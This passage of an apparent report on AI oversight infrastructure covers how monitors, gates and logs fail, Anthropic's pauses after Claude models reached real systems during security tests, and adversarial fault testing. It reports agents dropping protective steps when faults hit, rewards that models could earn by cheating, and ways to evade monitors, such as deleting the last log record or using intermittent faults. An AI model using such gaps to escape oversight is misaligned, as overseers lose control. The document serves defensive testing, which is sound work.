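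Its simulations also show why a plan to return to a safe state may not be enough. Attempts to roll back failed actions succeeded only 53% of the time, partly because some tasks could not be reversed. Without a monitor for actions in progress, every simulated violation continued, compared with 24% when the monitor was present. The simulations assumed a detection rate for the monitor, so these figures are weak evidence about real robots. They do illustrate that when any gate fails closed, it blocks the next action but doesn't stop one already under way.

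Software agents can also get stuck halfway through a task. Suppose an agent replacing a service's access key has deleted the old key but not yet installed the new one when the gate fails. If the gate blocks every action while it is down, the service stays broken until the gate is restored. If the gate itself depends on that service, neither can recover without help.

A company can prevent most such cases by approving a multi-step operation as a unit, together with instructions for undoing it. When the gate fails, the agent may finish or undo the current operation within, say, ten minutes, using only the commands in the approved plan, but may not start another. An agent that staff are halting for bad behaviour should not get this allowance, because it could use the time to do more damage. Installing a new key before deleting the old one is also better, because the agent can then stop at any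 point without breaking the service.

Older industries have faced the same difficulty. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt machines, contrasts an escalator, which has a red stop button, with a process plant, which has to shut down in sequence. Even an escalator can injure riders if it stops suddenly. Agents that share work are even harder to stop, because stopping one may leave the activity running elsewhere.

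### Pausing a whole programme

A developer can also fail closed by suspending an entire activity until its oversight is adequate. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026, after Claude models reached real systems during security evaluations.

Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own evaluations. It resumed internal evaluations after adding its real-time classifier, searching recent transcripts and moving its high-risk tests to stronger isolation. External evaluations have since resumed under conditions set by Anthropic, which include no internet access by default, a check of the test environment before every evaluation, and a monitor that ends the exercise if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

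The company also paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. For several weeks it did not train unreleased models on its higher-risk tasks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some tasks were waiting for human review and others for an improved classifier. Resuming the safer work first limited the disruption without forcing a decision about the rest.

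An earlier halt began with overloaded reviewers. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one, and staff couldn't keep up with the flaws. The company had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this might teach them to hide their thinking.

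In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that manages them. This was closer to failing static than to failing closed, because the freeze blocked only changes. Meanwhile, staff tested the existing tasks and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from broken instructions to rewards that a model could earn by cheating. They reinstated flagged tasks only after fixing them.

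The 10% figure suggests that the overloaded review process had in effect been failing open. Tasks kept entering training whether or not anyone had time to examine them properly, although nobody had chosen that policy. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. New work should stop automatically when the queue of unreviewed work reaches a set length, because people under pressure to keep going may never decide that the backlog justifies a halt.

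It also helps to decide at the start of a pause what conditions must be met before work restarts. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, it set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old job. Most teams had met them by early summer. Criteria that a company writes in advance are harder to relax quietly when a product launch is approaching. Still, Anthropic set the conditions for its own pauses and judged whether it had met them. It plans to work with METR on an independent review of the incidents, which could also examine whether those conditions were adequate.

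### What the law requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act bear on these choices. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Qin and colleagues connect this obligation with continuous monitoring and structured recovery. Developers may achieve this resilience through redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It does not specify which checks should fail open or closed, or for how long.

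Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", using a stop button or something similar. For a robot or an agent in the middle of replacing a key, the hard part is deciding what counts as a safe state. The articles also cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. An AI developer's own coding agents would probably fall outside that class, even if they had enough access to take down the company's systems.

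Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Engineers would most want guidance on these points during an outage. For instance, a halt that wipes an agent's memory might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

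In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. Perez points out that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of gradual, evidence-based return. The episode also shows the danger of a stop mechanism that is too coarse, because a company that can only halt everything at once will hesitate to use it.

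Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after filtering. The true share is probably lower, because harm that somebody prevented early is less likely to be reported. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving agents or physical harm usually lacked the technical means, while cases of informational or economic harm more often lacked the legal authority or an institution to exercise it.

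To fill these gaps, Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at every site where a halt is possible, emergency powers to order a halt at the level of infrastructure such as cloud services, and access for regulators and independent evaluators to the evidence that would justify a halt. Perez also proposes safeguards for when the stop fails. For oversight infrastructure, the duty would need to apply explicitly during outages. Otherwise, a developer could comply with a stop button that doesn't work when its login system is down.

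## How can recovery modes be tested against an adversary?

A stop button that depends on the login system can pass every test for years if nobody tries it while that system is down. Emergency software often has this problem because it rarely runs, so its bugs can remain long after engineers have fixed those in everyday code.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 92% of those, the software had detected an error that it could have survived, and then handled it wrongly.

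Simple tests of the error-handling code would have caught the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some error handlers did nothing except write a line to the log, and others still contained a programmer's "TODO" note. A monitor whose code counts a timeout as "nothing found" has the same kind of flaw.

With only 48 catastrophic failures, the 58% could be off by about 14 percentage points either way, and AI monitors may differ from databases. Still, these systems had already been thoroughly tested, and developers of newer and less widely used oversight software have probably tested theirs less.

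Cloudflare had a similar gap. After its failsafe caused the loss of customers' logs in November 2024, the company admitted that it had "neglected to regularly test" whether the wider system could cope when the failsafe opened. It already ran regular "cut tests", which check that its systems survive the loss of a data centre or a network failure, but these did not cover the extra work that the failsafe created. Cloudflare therefore promised regular "overload tests" as well. Oversight infrastructure needs both kinds of test, because a monitor can fail when its server goes down or when it suddenly receives forty times its usual traffic.

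### Fault injection and chaos engineering

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault at a chosen point in a system and observing what happens. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe for engineers to wait for them in a live system.

Chaos engineering uses fault injection in controlled experiments on whole systems, preferably the live ones. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, describe how the video service Netflix does this. One of their examples is a test of the service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching:

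1. **State what should stay true.** Netflix counts how many videos its users start each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern. The hypothesis is that this number will barely change if the bookmark service fails.
2. **Inject the fault.** Engineers make the bookmark service appear unavailable.
3. **Limit the harm.** They do this only for a small group of users, and may stop early if other measurements suggest trouble.
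4. **Compare.** They check the number of videos started against a control group that had no fault.

Netflix's Chaos Monkey tool shuts down machines at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. About once a month, Netflix also simulated the loss of an entire cloud region. Its engineers changed code and settings hundreds of times a day, so test results soon went out of date. Basiri and colleagues therefore recommend automating experiments so that they can be repeated.

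An AI gate needs a different measure from Netflix's. If the gate fails open, agents complete at least as many actions as before, so an experiment that counted completed actions would miss the failure. Testers should instead look for any violation of a specific guarantee, such as "no deployment happens without approval".

### Fault tests on AI agents

Most fault tests on AI agents have measured whether the agents finish their work. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) ran 1,280 trials of agents on tasks such as booking travel, many with injected timeouts, rate limits or incomplete data. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20% and found that most of their 15 models did nearly as well as without faults. But an agent can finish a task by skipping a safeguard that has stopped working.

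In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on tasks that included a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it. They measured whether agents completed the task separately from whether they kept the protection. When faults targeted the protective service, agents dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random faults. Agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where they dropped the protection, so a test that checked only task completion would have counted those 39 as successes.

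Part of the difference between targeted and random faults arose because the two groups of runs did not encounter faults equally often. Such tests also need a control group. In this experiment, agents acted without a required protection in 84 of 251 runs even with no injected faults, and a tester who had run only the faulty condition might have blamed the faults for every such case. The models were mostly older or cheaper, so the rates may be quite different for the strongest agents.

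In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues put a gate outside the agent to check each sensitive operation just before it happened. They observed 97 losses of protection without the gate and none in 576 planned runs with it. However, a gate that blocked every operation would also have prevented all losses. After a fault, one model completed 9 of 35 tasks when the gate only blocked unsafe actions, but 21 of 33 when the gate also gave instructions for meeting the missing requirement. Testers should therefore measure whether protection survives and whether the agent can still complete legitimate tasks.

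The faults in that experiment disabled the protective services but left the gate running. A test of recovery modes also has to break the gate and the monitors, and little published work covers this. Qin and colleagues, for example, leave backups and watchdogs for their robot-governing system to future work.

Tests that inject subtle faults may be especially revealing. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the responses the agent receives. Across five combinations of model and setup, agents passed about 92% of tests in which a tool call failed, but only about 48% of those in which the tool returned bad data. A monitor model might have the same weakness. If so, it would handle an empty transcript marked "error" better than a transcript missing its middle.

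### Choosing the worst fault and the worst moment

Chaos Monkey picks machines at random, which imitates hardware failure reasonably well but an adversary poorly. In an adversarial test, the tester chooses which faults to cause, and when, to weaken a guarantee as much as possible. The tester also sends harmless test events throughout the fault and the recovery to check whether a violation would get through at each stage.

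A high average detection rate over random faults can hide a fault that is never detected. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) reports 2,000 trials that each deleted one randomly chosen record from an agent's log. A hash chain alone detected 88.2% of the deletions. The rest were presumably at the end of the log, where no later entry depends on the missing one. If so, an adversary could escape detection every time by deleting the last record. Regularly certifying the latest hash raised detection to 100%.

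Combinations of events deserve particular attention because 77% of the failures in Yuan and colleagues' sample needed more than one event to trigger them. In 88% of those, the order of the events mattered. Three events were enough to trigger 90% of all failures. More than half of the failures involved starting a service, so the restart phase needs at least as much testing as the outage itself.

A company can begin choosing which faults to inject by reviewing its own incident reports and listing everything its monitors depend on. It can also use other people's incidents. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) based its faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects that connect agents to tools. These faults include permanent, brief and intermittent ones. An intermittent fault is a good test of a watcher that raises an alarm only after three missed heartbeats in a row,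 because a monitor that repeatedly misses two heartbeats and then sends one would never trigger the alarm.

The simulated faults should include unavailable staff. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes Google's annual disaster exercise, which deliberately excludes some experts and leaders. When Google simulated an earthquake at its headquarters, a system for tracking approvals switched to its backup successfully. But all the critical approvers were at headquarters, so they were unavailable, and only they could name replacements. Staff elsewhere had to take over on-call duty, but the simulated outage also affected the system they needed to redirect alerts to themselves.

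NIST's catalogue includes an optional measure for this kind of testing, *CP-4(5) Self-Challenge* (copied on myctrl.tools). An organisation using it deliberately disrupts its own system, for instance by disabling critical components or altering privileges. The organisation chooses what to disrupt and may leave out its monitors.

### A test grid

The grid below combines six faults with five phases. Onset is the period before anyone has reacted, and backlog is the period when the monitor reviews what it missed. Each cell describes what should happen under the defaults suggested earlier.

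| Fault | Onset | Degraded mode | Failover | Restart | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor down | An alarm reaches a person | Logging continues and fewer agents run | The backup catches a violation sent during the switch | Agents wait until the monitor detects a test event | The monitor finds violations sent during the outage |
| Monitor slow | An alarm reports the growing wait | A timeout never counts as "nothing found" | The backup can handle full traffic | Retries do not overload the monitor again | The monitor reads the riskiest entries first |
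| Monitor wrongly reports that it is healthy | A missed test event raises an alarm | Reconciliation lists every action without a verdict | The missed test event triggers the switch | Staff wait for a correct verdict before declaring a repair | Unjudged actions still count as unreviewed |
| Log store full | An alarm sounds before the store is full | Agents stop before the buffer overflows | The second store accepts entries from every path | Entries in the buffer survive | The log marks the start and end of any gap |
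| Stale policy | The gate reports the age of its copy | Risky permissions lapse after 15 minutes | The backup refuses a permission withdrawn just before the switch | The gate cannot start with an older policy | Review finds actions that the old policy wrongly allowed |
| Alert channel lost | The second channel reports the loss | If no channel works, someone reads the verdicts directly | A test alert arrives by the second channel | Alerts held during the outage arrive | A new urgent alert stands out among the old ones |

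The grid has 30 cells, each with one fault. The six faults also form 30 ordered pairs, or 150 combinations if the second fault can arrive in any of the five phases. A company can start with the pairs that would remove both a check and the evidence that it was missing, such as a failed monitor followed by a full log store.

### One cell in full: a stale policy during failover

This test covers the case described earlier in which the main gate fails just after an administrator withdraws an agent's permission to deploy software. The system reports the withdrawal to the administrator as complete only after the backup has confirmed it.

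**Hypothesis.** Once the administrator has received that confirmation, neither gate accepts the withdrawn permission, whatever happens to the main gate.

The tester first builds an isolated copy of both gates, the policy database, the recorder and the alert system. A script stands in for the agent and can deploy only to a dummy server, which keeps its own list of the commands it carries out.

In the control run, which has no fault, the script sends one deployment command before the withdrawal and one after it. The first should succeed and the second should fail. If either result is wrong, the test is invalid and the tester has to repair the set-up before continuing.

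**Test.**

1. The administrator withdraws the permission and waits for confirmation.
2. The tester shuts down the main gate.
3. Every second, the script sends the forbidden deployment command. It also sends a harmless command that the current policy allows, to distinguish a working gate from one that refuses everything.
4. After the backup has been in charge for two minutes, the tester restarts the main gate. The script continues until the main gate has been back in charge for another two minutes.
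5. The tester compares the dummy server's list with the gates' decisions and the log.

The recovery mode passes the test if the dummy server has carried out no forbidden command, the log contains every attempt that reached a gate, an alarm about the failed gate reached a person within five minutes, and the allowed commands worked again within 30 seconds of the shutdown. A single forbidden deployment means failure, even if the gates refused hundreds of others.

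The tester then repeats the test, shutting down the main gate at different moments. Suppose a bug makes the backup load an old policy only if the main gate fails during one particular half-second in the minute after a withdrawal. With one withdrawal a day, a shutdown at a random time would have about a 1 in 170,000 chance of exposing the bug. Testing a shutdown at each quarter-second of that minute takes 240 runs, about two of which hit the half-second when the bug occurs.

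Ma and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test with scripted operations whose authority had become outdated after approval, for example because somebody had revoked it. A design that relied on the earlier approval rejected none of the 112 operations, while one that rechecked authority immediately before each operation rejected all of them, including those where the authorisation service was unavailable. The second design still allowed recovery when the authority was valid.

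### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what a company needs to know:

- **Unmonitored actions:** the number that took place, counted from the records of the system that carried them out.
- **Time to notice:** the time from the start of the fault until a person acknowledges the alarm. An alarm sent to somebody who is asleep has not yet achieved anything.
- **Time to verified restoration:** the time from the start of the fault until every guarantee has passed its check and staff have dealt with the backlog.
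- **Test events missed:** the number of test events that did not lead to the correct response, out of the number sent, with a separate figure for each phase.

Suppose a monitor fails at 10:00. The watcher sends an alarm at 10:04, and an engineer acknowledges it at 10:11. The monitor restarts at 10:30 and finishes the backlog at 12:10, and the last guarantee passes its check at 12:40. The time to notice is 11 minutes and the time to verified restoration is 2 hours 40 minutes. An ordinary availability report would probably list a 30-minute outage.

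With separate figures for each phase, good results from long quiet periods cannot hide failures in short dangerous ones. If a monitor detects all 980 test events sent during normal operation and none of the 20 sent during failover, its overall detection rate is still 98%. For the same reason, companies should report the worst result for each measure alongside the average.

The record used for counting has to be independent of the system under test. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), which tested software for governing agents' use of outside services, kept a separate record of what happened in each of 2,400 runs, so an action that happened twice could be detected even if the software replied "ok". Matching records of runs with and without the fault also help. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) produces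 these, but users still have to compare them by hand.

### What 300 clean trials can establish

Suppose a company runs 300 trials of one kind of fault and the monitor misses none of the test events. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of such a clean result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

That is just under 5%, so the company can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. After *n* independent trials with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. The limit is about 10% after 30 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. A single miss in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

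Testing each of the 30 cells 300 times requires 9,000 trials. At ten minutes each, these would take about two months on one test copy, or just over six days on ten. A large AI developer could manage this, especially since scripts can run most of the trials. Cells that require a person to answer a phone at night will have far fewer trials, and the company should report the weaker limit for those.

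The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* used 12 scenarios with 50 variations of the data in each, and cautions that the variations "do not create 50 independent fault models". Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures they studied would happen every time, given the right sequence of events. If a sequence doesn't trigger such a bug, running it 300 times is no better than running it once. Trials should therefore vary in timing, traffic, path and order of events.

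Even with independent trials, the 1% limit applies only to the faults that the company tested, under conditions like those it sampled. It is also an average over those conditions, whereas an adversary can choose when to attack. Suppose the monitor always fails under one of 200 equally likely conditions and works under the rest. The average miss rate is then 0.5%, and 300 random trials have a 22% chance of never including the bad condition (0.995³⁰⁰). An adversary who discovers that condition can get past the monitor every time. The company should therefore keep two sets of results, one from random trials, which supports the statistical limit, and one from a deliberate search for the worst case. It is encouraging if the search finds no failures, but no simple formula converts that result into a limit on the miss rate.

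Test results also go out of date when a monitor, gate or policy system changes, so the company should at least repeat the cells which that part affects. The tests should continue until recovery is complete. Otherwise, testers are likely to leave the restart and backlog columns of the grid empty, because a test feels finished once the backup takes over. Open Security Architecture lists another optional NIST measure that includes a full return to a known state when an organisation tests its emergency plans.

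### Do the tests endanger live oversight?

Deliberately breaking a monitor can cause the gap in oversight that the test is meant to prevent. Google's disaster exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost the company revenue. In oversight infrastructure, a mistake could let real agents act unmonitored, and an adversary who knew the test schedule could wait for a test before acting. Staff might also dismiss a real alarm as part of the exercise.

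Most of the tests can run on isolated copies. Yuan and colleagues found that three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures they studied, even though many had first occurred on large clusters. A small copy should therefore expose most mistakes in the logic of a gate or monitor. It is less useful for testing overload, and the *Weathering the Unexpected* article warns that a test environment's settings may differ considerably from the live ones.

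Before every run, the tester should verify that the copy is isolated, because network settings may change between runs and evaluators may run the same test thousands of times. Anthropic asks outside evaluators of its models' cybersecurity skills to verify before each evaluation that the environment's only outside connection is to the model. Before starting a series of evaluations, they should also look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

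This check is even more important when the test disables a monitor, because that monitor may be the only thing that would detect a leak. A script can take a few seconds just before each run to try to reach an outside address, and cancel the run if it connects.

Some tests still have to run on the live system, because only it has the real settings and traffic. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, a 2025 review of writing on chaos engineering, found few sources that discussed live experiments, even though running them is one of the method's main principles. Netflix makes such experiments safer by limiting a fault to selected users. In the same way, a company can make its monitor appear to be down only for a scripted test agent, while real agents remain monitored as usual.

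That technique can't show whether the backup could handle everyone's traffic. To test a full live failover, the company can pause its agents and generate artificial traffic instead. If idle agents cost $5,000 an hour, as in the earlier example, a ten-minute test every month costs $10,000 a year. That is a small expense compared with the harm if the backup turned out not to work during a real outage.

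Before every live test, the company should also write down the conditions for stopping it. For example, the test could end immediately if a real action misses a required check, a real alert waits more than a minute, or the test lasts longer than planned. The mechanism for stopping the test must not depend on anything the test disables, and staff should try it before injecting the first fault. Google requires a plan for reversing each test and staffs a command centre that follows all the tests in progress. A command centre for oversight tests could also tell staff whether an alarm belongs to the exercise, but they should treat the alarm as real until they have asked.

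A list of failed cells would help an attacker, so only the people who run the tests and make the repairs should have access to the detailed results and the schedule. The AI agents that the monitors cover should not be able to read them either. The company can give senior management and outside reviewers the number of failures, their severity and the repair times, and release more detail once it has fixed the faults.

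A company new to this can start with a few safe tests, as Google did, and add riskier ones later. Google also lets teams exempt a service they already know would fail a test, because causing an outage would teach them nothing new, but the service counts as having failed. Teams cannot exempt a service just because they expect it to pass.
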